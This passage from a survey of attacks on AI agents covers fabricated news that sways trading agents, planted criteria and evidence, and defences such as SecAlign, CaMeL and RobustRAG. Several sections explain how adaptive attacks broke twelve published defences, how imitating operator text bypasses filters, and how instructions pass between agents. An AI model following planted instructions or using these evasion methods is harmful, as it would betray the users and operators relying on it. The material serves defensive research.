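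The gap between false information and commands is less general than it looks. A quarter of the commands told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Without those, the rate for commands is 16.2%. The commands were also familiar ones that nobody had refined. The categories overlap too, because the published example of one-sided evidence includes an instruction to consider nothing else.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found the opposite order. They tested a team of agents built on GPT-4.1 and altered 10% of the news articles or social media posts that it read. Fabricated news moved 19% to 22% of decisions to the attacker's chosen action, and instructions hidden in posts moved 24% to 30%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only moves to the chosen action counted as successes, which is a stricter measure than counting any change. Together, the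 two studies show that false news can change a trade without containing a command, but not that it always works better than a command.

Wang and Saxena also tested 22 stories based on events that have moved real share prices. When a story changed the agent's decision, the change was in the intended direction 87% of the time. Stories about regulation succeeded most often, at 67%, and vague talk of momentum or collapse least often, at 26%. Good news usually succeeded more often than bad news. A report of unexpectedly high earnings succeeded in 71% of runs, compared with 22% for one of low earnings. Wang and Saxena explain that the agent owned no shares, so good news could prompt it to buy, but bad news often left it with nothing to do.

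This explanation raises a doubt about whether the arrest story's effect matters for ten of the 15 stocks. The agent owned none of these ten and had planned to do nothing, so the story presumably changed "hold" to "sell". The prompt describes selling as a way to close a position, but the agent had no position to close. A real broker might reject such an order or treat it as a bet that the price will fall. On the other five stocks, the story stopped a planned purchase, which clearly matters.

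### Credibility cues and the agent's position

Wang and Saxena edited successful stories one feature at a time to find out what persuaded the agent. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the story still reported the chief executive's arrest. Adding a hedge, such as a note that the report was unconfirmed, reduced success by 60% to 80%. Length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

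That conclusion rests on little data, since they tested each edited story on one stock, five times. Some of the edits also changed the evidence. One of the "sources" they removed was a trading halt, a pause in trading that an exchange imposes. A halt would support the claim of an arrest, so it is sensible for an agent to give the story less weight without it. Hedging also does not always stop a story from changing decisions. The takeover rumour printed in the paper is described as unconfirmed, and takeover rumours changed 78% of decisions.

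In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked small open models to forecast 500 events whose outcomes were already known, such as elections and company failures, and planted fabricated articles among the news the models retrieved. Of the forecasts that an attack could flip, one article moved 56% across the 50% line and five moved 74%. Part of this is noise, because five neutral articles moved 30%. With genuine news, one model put the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 at 15%. Five fabricated articles raised it to 95%. The publisher's name had almost no effect. Fabricated articles raised the average forecast by 21.5 percentage points when they were attributed to a major news agency and by 21.2 when they were attributed to an obscure website.

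Wang and Saxena interpret this as a difference between traders and forecasters. A simpler explanation is that Lu and Zhang altered a label attached to the article, while Wang and Saxena altered its sentences. A model that ignores who published a text but responds to its wording would produce both results. The medical models in the Mount Sinai study similarly accepted false advice written in the style of a clinical note.

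The results also depended on what the agent already planned to do. An invented panel of indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. The panel was written to encourage buying, so an agent that already planned to buy had no reason to change its decision, although Wang and Saxena suggest that real indicators protected the planned purchases. In another test, no attack succeeded once the agent owned the stock. It had already decided to sell, so bad news could only confirm its decision. Both low rates partly reflect agreement between the attacker and the agent, and the researchers warn against reading the zero rate as robustness.

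Trading instructions chosen for other reasons can offer some protection against fabricated news. Across five stocks, false stories succeeded 70% of the time against an agent told to trade aggressively and 28% of the time against one told to trade only with high confidence. The cautious agent ignored every false story about the three stocks it had planned to leave alone, but stories about the two it had planned to buy still succeeded 70% of the time.

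Adding other news did not help. The most effective stories still succeeded every time among 240 other headlines. However, those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the story. Denials quickly followed the false reports of 2013 and 2025, so an agent that checks the market once each morning would probably read the denial along with the false report. Wang and Saxena leave testing the effect of denials to future work.

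### Why text alone cannot expose a good fake

A filter might try to recognise fabricated news before the agent reads it. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that sees only the text will fail against a well-made fake, because a false report of an arrest can use exactly the same words as a true one. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, makes the argument precise:

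P(fake | text) = P(text | fake) × P(fake) ÷ [P(text | fake) × P(fake) + P(text | true) × P(true)]

If the text is equally likely in a fake report and a true one, P(text | fake) and P(text | true) cancel. Since P(fake) and P(true) add up to 1, this leaves:

P(fake | text) = P(fake)

Suppose 20% of sudden reports that a chief executive has been arrested are false. After processing one, the filter should still estimate a 20% chance that it is false. It can block more fakes only by blocking more true reports too, so a filter that stops 90% of the fakes also stops 90% of the true reports. The agent would then miss the news its owner most wants it to act on.

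The experiments on wording are consistent with this argument. They showed that small changes in form decided whether the attack worked, but they didn't test whether form differs between true and false reports. Real breaking news also names sources and uses urgent language. If it does so as often as fake news does, those features can't help the agent tell the two apart, however strongly it reacts to them. Attackers also have a strong reason to include these features, because the fake story fails without them.

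Wang and Saxena did not train a filter to test whether fakes really are that hard to distinguish. Lu and Zhang tested one that measures how predictable an article's wording is to a language model, since generated text tends to be more predictable than a journalist's. When set to wrongly remove 5% of genuine articles, the filter removed all of the fakes. They then made the generator choose less predictable words. The filter caught only 31% of these fakes, and the rest still flipped 67% of forecasts.

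With the same 20% starting point, an article that this filter flagged would at first have had an 83% chance of being fake (0.2 ÷ [0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8]). After the attacker adapted, that chance would have fallen to 61%, so the text still carried some information. But an article that passed the filter would then have had a 15% chance of being fake, hardly better than the original 20%. The argument therefore describes a limit that a competent attacker can approach but may not reach in practice.

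Evidence from outside the text can do much better. The details that make a story persuasive, such as a trading halt, are often checkable. Suppose the exchange's list shows 95% of genuine halts by the time the agent looks, and none of the invented ones. A missing entry then raises the chance that the report is fake from 20% to 83%, and the attacker can't change that by rewording the story. Vague rumours are harder to check, but they also influenced the agent less.

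The outside evidence has to be something the attacker cannot write. Lu and Zhang tried accepting articles only from the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their collection. This stopped articles from unknown publishers, but the attack regained its full effect when the fake articles carried the names of accepted publishers. A digital signature would prevent that forgery, but it proves only where a report came from. The 2013 tweet did come from the AP's account, so it would have passed a check on its origin.

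A second source helps only if it has its own evidence. In 2025, an agent could have found the tariff story on both CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters was citing CNBC.

### Larger models, real feeds and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on larger models. GPT-4o, also from 2024, ignored the fake indicators and the invented agreement between sources, apparently because both contradicted data in its prompt. It still changed 93% of its decisions after a false report of an arrest or resignation, which nothing in the prompt contradicted. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, changed 45% of its decisions overall, about the same as GPT-4o's 44%. It ignored the arrest and resignation reports when it owned no shares, but they succeeded in 33% to 100% of runs on the three stocks it held.

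In these tests the false story appeared at the end of the news, under a heading that marked it as adversarial. Because real attackers don't label false stories, the researchers ran another test in which the story came first, formatted as an ordinary headline. This test used three stocks and the 12 stories that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the start |
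|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

On the labelled test alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seemed immune. The two conditions differ in both position and label, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more. The figures for Gemini and Claude are the most relevant to current agents because both models date from 2026, while the rest of the study relies mostly on older models.

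Dividing the work among several agents produced the largest differences. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the hierarchy, three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views for two rounds before the trader reads the whole discussion. All used GPT-4o-mini and covered eight stocks. The last column corrects for arrangements that would have decided differently from the single agent even without an attack.

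| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's normal decision | Changed from its own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Hierarchy | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The false story reached the other agents in every run. In the hierarchy, the aggregator combined it with the other analysts' views in a cautious summary, and the trader usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to each other until they seemed to the trader to agree.

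The hierarchy's 9% is impressive, but the trader might have ignored a true report of an arrest as readily as the false one, and the experiment did not test this. Wang and Saxena report a false-alarm rate of about zero, but they measured it on ordinary news with no attack. All three analysts read the same feed, so they had no independent way of knowing whether the story was true. Testing each arrangement on matched pairs of true and false reports would settle the question.

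A hierarchy of agents can also be manipulated through the agent that makes the final decision. In the system Na and colleagues tested, this was the risk manager, and they added a statement to its input that somebody in authority had suspended the risk limits. This changed over 95% of decisions, regardless of what the other agents had advised. The attack requires access to the system itself, which an attacker who can only post online does not have. They also found that majority voting helps only when the misled agents are in the minority.

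Selecting sources more strictly can leave an agent with a larger share of fabricated news. Lu and Zhang gave one forecaster a stricter test of relevance, which made it more accurate on genuine news. But the fabricated articles addressed the question directly, so they passed the test more easily than real ones, and their share of the articles it kept rose from 41% to 74%. Forecasting from each article separately, as certified aggregation does, worked better as long as most of the articles were genuine.

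Wang and Saxena also propose defences they did not test, such as acting only on claims that appear in a company's official filings, or limiting how far any single unverified report can change a portfolio. Robinhood's caps on trade size are a crude form of such a limit. A cap reduces the damage from a false report without anyone having to decide whether the report is true, but it reduces the profit from true reports equally.

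### Many agents and one post

Even if a false story loses each customer little money, it could disturb a market if thousands of agents traded on it at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each agent controlled $20,000, half of it borrowed, and a false story that encouraged buying led it to place orders worth about $16,000. Ten thousand agents would place about $160 million of buy orders for one stock. Human traders tend to disagree about a rumour, so some sell while others buy. Wang and Saxena expect less disagreement among agents that read the same feeds and run on a few models.

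The researchers did not test a population of agents, and their results suggest a more varied response. The agent's plans and instructions changed the success rate by tens of percentage points, and real customers hold different stocks and give different instructions. The reference agent was also much simpler than the ones Robinhood offers, with no tools to look for a second source. The researchers chose a cheap, fast model because the chance to profit from news passes quickly. Robinhood's customers can choose far stronger models, and nobody appears to have published this test on those models. However, many customers will probably use GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three, because it is free until the end of the year.

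Estimates of the financial damage come from backtests, which replay past prices and calculate what the agent would have earned. The replayed prices do not respond to the agent's orders. This hardly matters for one $16,000 order in a large company's shares, but for ten thousand simultaneous orders, the effect on the price matters most. Early orders would push the price up, later agents would pay more, and other traders might sell to them. An attacker could profit by trading before the agents, but would need money and a brokerage account as well as a place to post the fabricated news.

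Backtests also show that a manipulated decision does not always lose money. When Wang and Saxena's agent read false good news every day for two months, it ended with $1,309 more on average than without the attack. Most of the gain came from one stock, the chipmaker Micron, and the average for the other five was $590. A campaign of false bad news left the agent with $309 less on average. The attacker controlled the trades in both cases, but market prices determined how much they gained or lost. Na and colleagues likewise found that their most successful attack, on the risk manager, typically did not change the portfolio's final value.

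*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers with much more access, who could alter an agent's tools, prompt, memory and account records as well as its news. The researchers replayed one month of prices for about 100 stocks, with $5,000 per agent and no trading fees. An agent that chose its own steps and tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% after the researchers added fabricated stories. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with the fabricated stories. The paper describes this as close to the agent's normal result but elsewhere reports a normal return of about 1%, so it is unclear how much the stories affected this agent.

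Falsified account records did far more harm to the second agent. The researchers made its software report that it still owned shares it had already sold. It kept selling them, so its bet against a rising market grew, and it lost 61% of its money. In the same kind of attack on the first agent, the software reported that the agent owned none of a stock it had just bought. The agent kept buying, the price rose, and its return increased to 9.8%. The true records remained intact in a separate file, so ordinary software could have prevented both errors by comparing each agent's reported holdings with that file before each order.

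## Keeping instructions apart from data: CaMeL and trained defences

A developer who wants an agent to read outside text without obeying it can train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. The developer can also change the software around the model, dividing the work so that the part that reads outside text has no power to act. Both approaches were designed to stop false instructions, so they do less against the false criteria and false evidence that can also corrupt a recommendation.

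### What trained defences teach a model to ignore

Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to give some sources of text priority over others. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, the operator's system prompt ranks above the user's messages, which rank above web pages and tool results. The model is trained on examples in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher one, and learns to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. The model should still follow requests that fit the operator's rules. For example, if an insurance customer asks, the agent should reply in Spanish but should not waive proof of ownership.

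StruQ, short for structured queries, has only two ranks, the prompt and the data. Its developers, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), put each in its own section of the input, between reserved markers. A filter deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so an outsider can't use them to open a new prompt section. The developers then train the model on ordinary tasks, some with an extra instruction planted in the data, where the correct answer responds only to the prompt. ResumeShield's fence is similar but lacks the training.

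SecAlign uses preference training, which shows the model a bad answer beside each good one. Every example has a planted instruction in the data, a proper answer that does the user's task and an obedient answer that does what the planted text asks. Training then increases this margin, compared with the same model before training:

margin = log P(proper answer | input) − log P(obedient answer | input)

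StruQ's training only makes the proper answer more likely, while SecAlign's also makes the model less likely to give an answer that follows the injected instruction. Meta SecAlign is a later version, released in 2025 as an open model.

All three methods train a model to ignore instructions from unauthorized sources, but they don't train it to detect false information such as an invented receipt. A false criterion falls somewhere between an instruction and a false claim, which may be why StruQ and SecAlign stopped only some of the Criteria Attacks.

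### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers usually test such defences on a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each defence. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from extracting harmful information. The automated attacks proposed a text, scored the model's response, and used the score to write a better one. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

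The adaptive attacks broke all twelve defences, most with success rates above 90%, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank accounts, fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, and the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Two other defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Attack success rates against these two rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. Against StruQ, the attacker made the model print a chosen phrase in every case tested.

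Many of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated the operator's system prompt. StruQ's filter removes the reserved markers, but a passage can sound like the operator without containing them. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness when they measured how models confuse one role with another.

Separate detectors did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. DataSentinel, which checks whether a text can distract a model from a simple test task, failed every time. In the published example, the attack redefined the answer labels without changing the answer's format. Nasr and colleagues remark that such redefinitions could be very hard to detect. Planted criteria also change what a label means, so they may be just as hard to detect.

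These attackers had far more computing power and many more attempts than most claimants or job applicants would, and in the detector tests they could see how confident the detector was after each attempt. The success rates therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary one will. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which would include most of the white text found in court filings. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

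Training may still be useful even though StruQ and SecAlign failed. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave real protection only when it included a search for new attacks as the model improved. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that trains alongside a group of defending models (The Hacker News, 2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Requiring them to finish the task matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

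On a selected set of scenarios in the 2025 study, the human competitors together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. OpenAI has since reported the opposite order in its own test, where the automated attacker GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in different words, so variety probably matters more than quantity.

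### Injection rates in autumn 2026

Current models resist known injections far better than 2025 models did. Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents and turns the best entries into a benchmark. The attacks try to make an agent steal data, delete files, compromise a system or send money. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives Gray Swan's results for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same month, uses a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

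The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with a detector tested on résumés, ran its own test, *FrontierBreach*, on longer office tasks. The test includes models released as late as November. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds within the allowed number of attempts.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
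| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 10.0% |
| FrontierBreach | Grok 4.5 | 5 | 91.4% |

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort. Its margins of error are about four percentage points for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap between them could be chance, but the gap between these models and Grok 4.5 is too large to be. A buyer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing a resistant model, but these results don't reliably show which of the leading models is the most resistant.

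A model's score also depends on the age of the attacks. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts when Anthropic released the model. In the September system card, the rate is 4.8%, after the reported set grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

The attacker's quality makes an even larger difference. Gray Swan also has an adaptive attacking program, Shade, which Anthropic uses to test coding agents in 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Without the special protections, the first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% against the same model in the same scenarios, again without the protections.

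Against Claude Fable 5.1, the newer version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced this to 12.80%. But at least one attack succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes would therefore hardly help against an attacker who could try 200 times unnoticed, though they would help a great deal against one with a single chance. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive to attackers, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely get so many attempts.

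All of the attacks that succeeded when probes were not in use were against an older model. When a classifier flags a request as likely to be dangerous cybersecurity work, Anthropic's software passes it from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. If the older model handled the rest of the 8,000 attempts, about 88% of the attacks that reached it worked. Fable 5.1's result is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests before they reached it. An operator needs to know which model will read an outsider's document, because a safeguard against one danger can increase another.

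Agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved the most. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. In September, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. The two tests may have used different attacks, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real improvement.

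In OpenAI's own test, 0.21% of indirect injection attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against its predecessor. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it, so Gray Swan's 8.5% success rate is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, even though it allows 15 attempts.

These tests measured whether an agent took an action that its user would never have wanted. None of them counted a changed recommendation as a successful attack. PromptArmor's example of an office task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy, but the attacks were meant to cause harms such as data theft and ransomware. A model that refuses 99.9% of commands to steal data might still recommend the wrong bond because of an invented credit rating.

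OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. David C reached a similar conclusion for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that month. The low attack success rates of autumn 2026 are consistent with this. If agents read injected pages a million times, a 0.1% success rate still means about a thousand successful attacks. David C's advice to limit an agent's power therefore still holds.

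### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), puts this advice into practice. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent between two language models. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but is never given outside text. That text goes to a second model, the reader, which has no tools.

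This division alone doesn't stop every attack. Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in a document. The planner produces the correct steps, which are to read the document, find the address and send the notes. An attacker who has edited the document can't change those steps, but can make the reader return a different address, and the agent then sends the notes there.

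CaMeL closes the gap with a third part, an interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model. An agent built this way works through a request in four steps:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the tools. When a line needs information from outside text, the interpreter sends the text to the reader and stores the answer as a variable, which the planner never sees.
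3. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, the tag records where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and its tags against policies written in code, which allow or deny it. One policy might let the agent send notes only to people who already have access to them.

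Outside text can still influence what the agent does. If the program books a hotel when the price is below $200 and asks the user otherwise, the web page that gives the price determines which of these happens, but it can't add a third option. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. It doesn't depend on the reader recognising an attack, so attackers can't defeat it with better wording, which is how they defeated the trained defences.

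CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. The remaining gap of seven percentage points is about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent completed. Many organisations would accept that gap for an agent that can move money.

Some of the drawbacks come from planning before reading. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of automated attacks, argues that such designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. For example, a research agent may learn from one document which document to open next, and a planner that has read neither can't always predict which one it will need. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that users may start to approve everything if the system asks for approval too often.

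*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, lists several other designs that use parts of the same idea. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity label data and enforce rules about where it may go. Progent lets developers write detailed rules about which tools an agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted add-ons in separate compartments.

### When one agent passes text to another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but many organisations divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised the answer, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the information to an outsider.

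The first two agents followed their plans exactly. The coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction, into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because outside text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that any system of this type loses the guarantee if even one tool returns untrusted text.

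Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The tags travel with the data, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL improved only slightly on separate protection, probably because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the boundary between agents. The successful attack on the three-agent system is better evidence that the boundary needs protection. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest with the strongest ones.

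The researchers ran these tests without any policies, so the results concern only whether an attacker could add steps to a plan. They do not show how well multi-CaMeL would stop an attacker from changing an address or a sum of money within a permitted step.

### Three supplier reports and one recommendation

Suppose a company asks a CaMeL agent to compare three suppliers of pumps, recommend the cheapest overall, and pay that supplier a deposit. Each supplier has sent a report that states its price and the share of its pumps that fail. Replacing a failed pump costs $500. Before anything opens the reports, the planner writes a program that extracts the two figures from each one and calculates:

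expected cost per pump = price + failure rate × $500

The program then recommends the supplier with the lowest cost and pays the deposit to the bank account listed in the company's own supplier register. With honest reports, the company should choose supplier B:

| Supplier | Price | True failure rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 4% | $120.00 |
| B | $105 | 1% | $110.00 |
| C | $108 | 0.5% | $110.50 |

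Supplier A could first try a false instruction, such as a hidden line that tells the agent to send the deposit to another account. The planner never receives this line, and the reader that does receive it can't make payments, so the deposit goes to the account in the register.

The attack is more likely to succeed if the planner's program takes the account number from the chosen supplier's report. The reader would then return whatever number the report contained, and the payment would be a normal step in the plan. A policy can stop this by accepting only account numbers whose tags show that they came from the register. Without that policy, CaMeL would let the diverted payment through, so the protection depends on someone having thought to write it.

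Supplier A might also plant a false criterion, such as a claim that buyers in this industry ignore failures covered by a warranty. The claim can't change the formula, which is already in the program. It could work if the planner had instead asked the reader which report was best, because the reader would then choose the criteria after reading the suppliers' text. Having the planner put the criteria into code therefore gives an operator some protection against reasoning hijacking. This is practical for prices and failure rates, but much harder for the originality of a scientific paper.

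False evidence defeats the design without breaking any of its rules. If supplier A reports a failure rate of 0.5% instead of 4%, its expected cost falls to $102.50, and the program recommends it. More generally, let xᵢ be the figures from supplier i's report and c the cost formula. The recommendation is:

recommended supplier = the i with the lowest c(xᵢ)

CaMeL protects c and the order of the steps, but supplier A still writes its own figures. The interpreter correctly records that the 0.5% came from A's report. The deposit goes to A's genuine account, as the policy requires, but A should not have won the contract.

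A stricter policy would not solve this. If the interpreter blocked any recommendation based on a supplier's own statements, it would block all three, because the honest figures for B and C also come from the suppliers. A payment policy works because the company can check account numbers against a trusted list, but it has no such list of failure rates.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They exclude attacks that change neither the agent's steps nor where its data goes, such as an email that causes the assistant to summarise it wrongly. They suggest that an application could use the tags to show users where each piece of content came from. In the pump example, the buyer would see that A's failure rate was A's own claim, and could ask for test results or contact A's other customers before signing.

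## Weighing sources separately: RobustRAG and related defences

Suppose the pump buyer's agent finds ten web pages that give supplier A's failure rate, and A has planted false figures on two of them. If the model reads all ten together, the two false pages can change how it interprets the other eight, for instance by claiming that the higher figures refer to a discontinued pump. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It prevents this by having the model answer the question from each page separately and then combining the ten answers.

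A planted page still controls the answer that the model draws from it, but it can't affect the other nine answers. This holds whether the page contains a false instruction, a false criterion or false evidence. CaMeL and the trained defences offer no such protection against false evidence. However, the method needs several sources on the same question, so it can't help an agent that has only an applicant's résumé.

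### How many false sources a majority can withstand

When the possible answers are fixed in advance, the system can simply choose the one with the most votes. Let a be the number of votes for the winner and b the number for the runner-up. An attacker who alters a source can move its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After c alterations, the winner has at least a − c votes and the runner-up at most b + c, so the winner is safe if:

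a − b > 2c

If ten answers split 8 to 2, altering two sources can narrow the vote to 6 to 4, which doesn't change the winner. Altering three can force a 5 to 5 tie.

Adding sources is less powerful if all the original ones still count. The winner then loses no votes, so the condition is a − b > c, and the attacker needs six new pages to force an 8–8 tie. But an agent usually reads a fixed number of search results, so each new page pushes out the lowest-ranked one. Xiang and colleagues therefore count the votes of the pages that remain and require a lead greater than the number of pages added. If two new pages push out two that supported the winner, the worst result is again 6 to 4. If they push out the two dissenters, the worst result is 8 to 2, and the attacker would need five new pages in total to force a tie.

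An operator never sees how the votes would have split without an attack, but can apply the rule for altered sources in reverse, starting from the votes the agent observes. If those votes split 8 to 2 and at most two pages are false, correcting the false pages could not have changed the winner. The false pages therefore did not decide the result, although the result may still be wrong because the honest pages may all be wrong.

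Xiang and colleagues tested the vote on multiple-choice questions about current events, using ten search results per question. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, answered 81% correctly without an attack. The researchers proved that its answers to 71% of the questions would stay correct whatever an attacker put in one added page. This guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker, whereas the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had no such proof. The attacker's best option is to control more pages than the operator expected.

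### Combining answers written in free text

Voting is harder when answers are free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" have to count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the distinct keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to reply from these keywords alone. Repeating a word on one page doesn't raise its count. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads the pages separately. A probability can't exceed one, which limits how much any single page can add to a word's total.

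With keywords, Mistral-7B answered 71% of the free-text questions correctly, and the guarantee covered 38%. Under the two attacks tested, accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% and 16% for the undefended model. The guarantee allows for the worst possible page, so a stronger attack might lower accuracy to as little as 38%. Depending on the version and task, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

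Keywords lose much of the detail in a long answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. It also answers from each document separately, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked search results. The main model then reads those documents together and writes the final answer.

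The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini given ten documents. In the attacked runs, one of the ten contained an injected instruction. Results for questions are the percentage answered correctly, and another model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task and attacked document | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, none | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| Questions, ranked first | 49 | 68 | 70 |
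| Questions, ranked last | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies, none | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, ranked first | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, ranked last | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no quality when there was no attack, but its guarantee depends on the model that checks for contradictions. If that model made no mistakes, honest documents agreed with each other, and false ones contradicted them, the largest consistent set would be exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues prove that even if the model makes mistakes at a limited rate, the chance of excluding every false document approaches certainty as the number of documents grows, provided no more than a fifth are false.

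The last step also weakens the protection that isolation provides, because a planted document could produce an honest answer when the model reads it alone, then mislead the model when it reads the selected documents together. The tests used two standard attacks, neither designed to do this.

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs from 50 search results, giving each result 10% less weight than the one above it. The top result should therefore appear in about four of the 20 pairs, while the bottom one has about a 2% chance of appearing at all. This explains why attacking the bottom result left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy unchanged at 77%, but attacking the top result cut it to 69%.

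Xiang and colleagues do not rely on search rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues reply that search engines have spent over two decades making such manipulation difficult. Relying on rank makes an attack more expensive, but a company that already pays to appear at the top of search results may consider the cost worthwhile. A high rank is also poor evidence that a particular figure is true.

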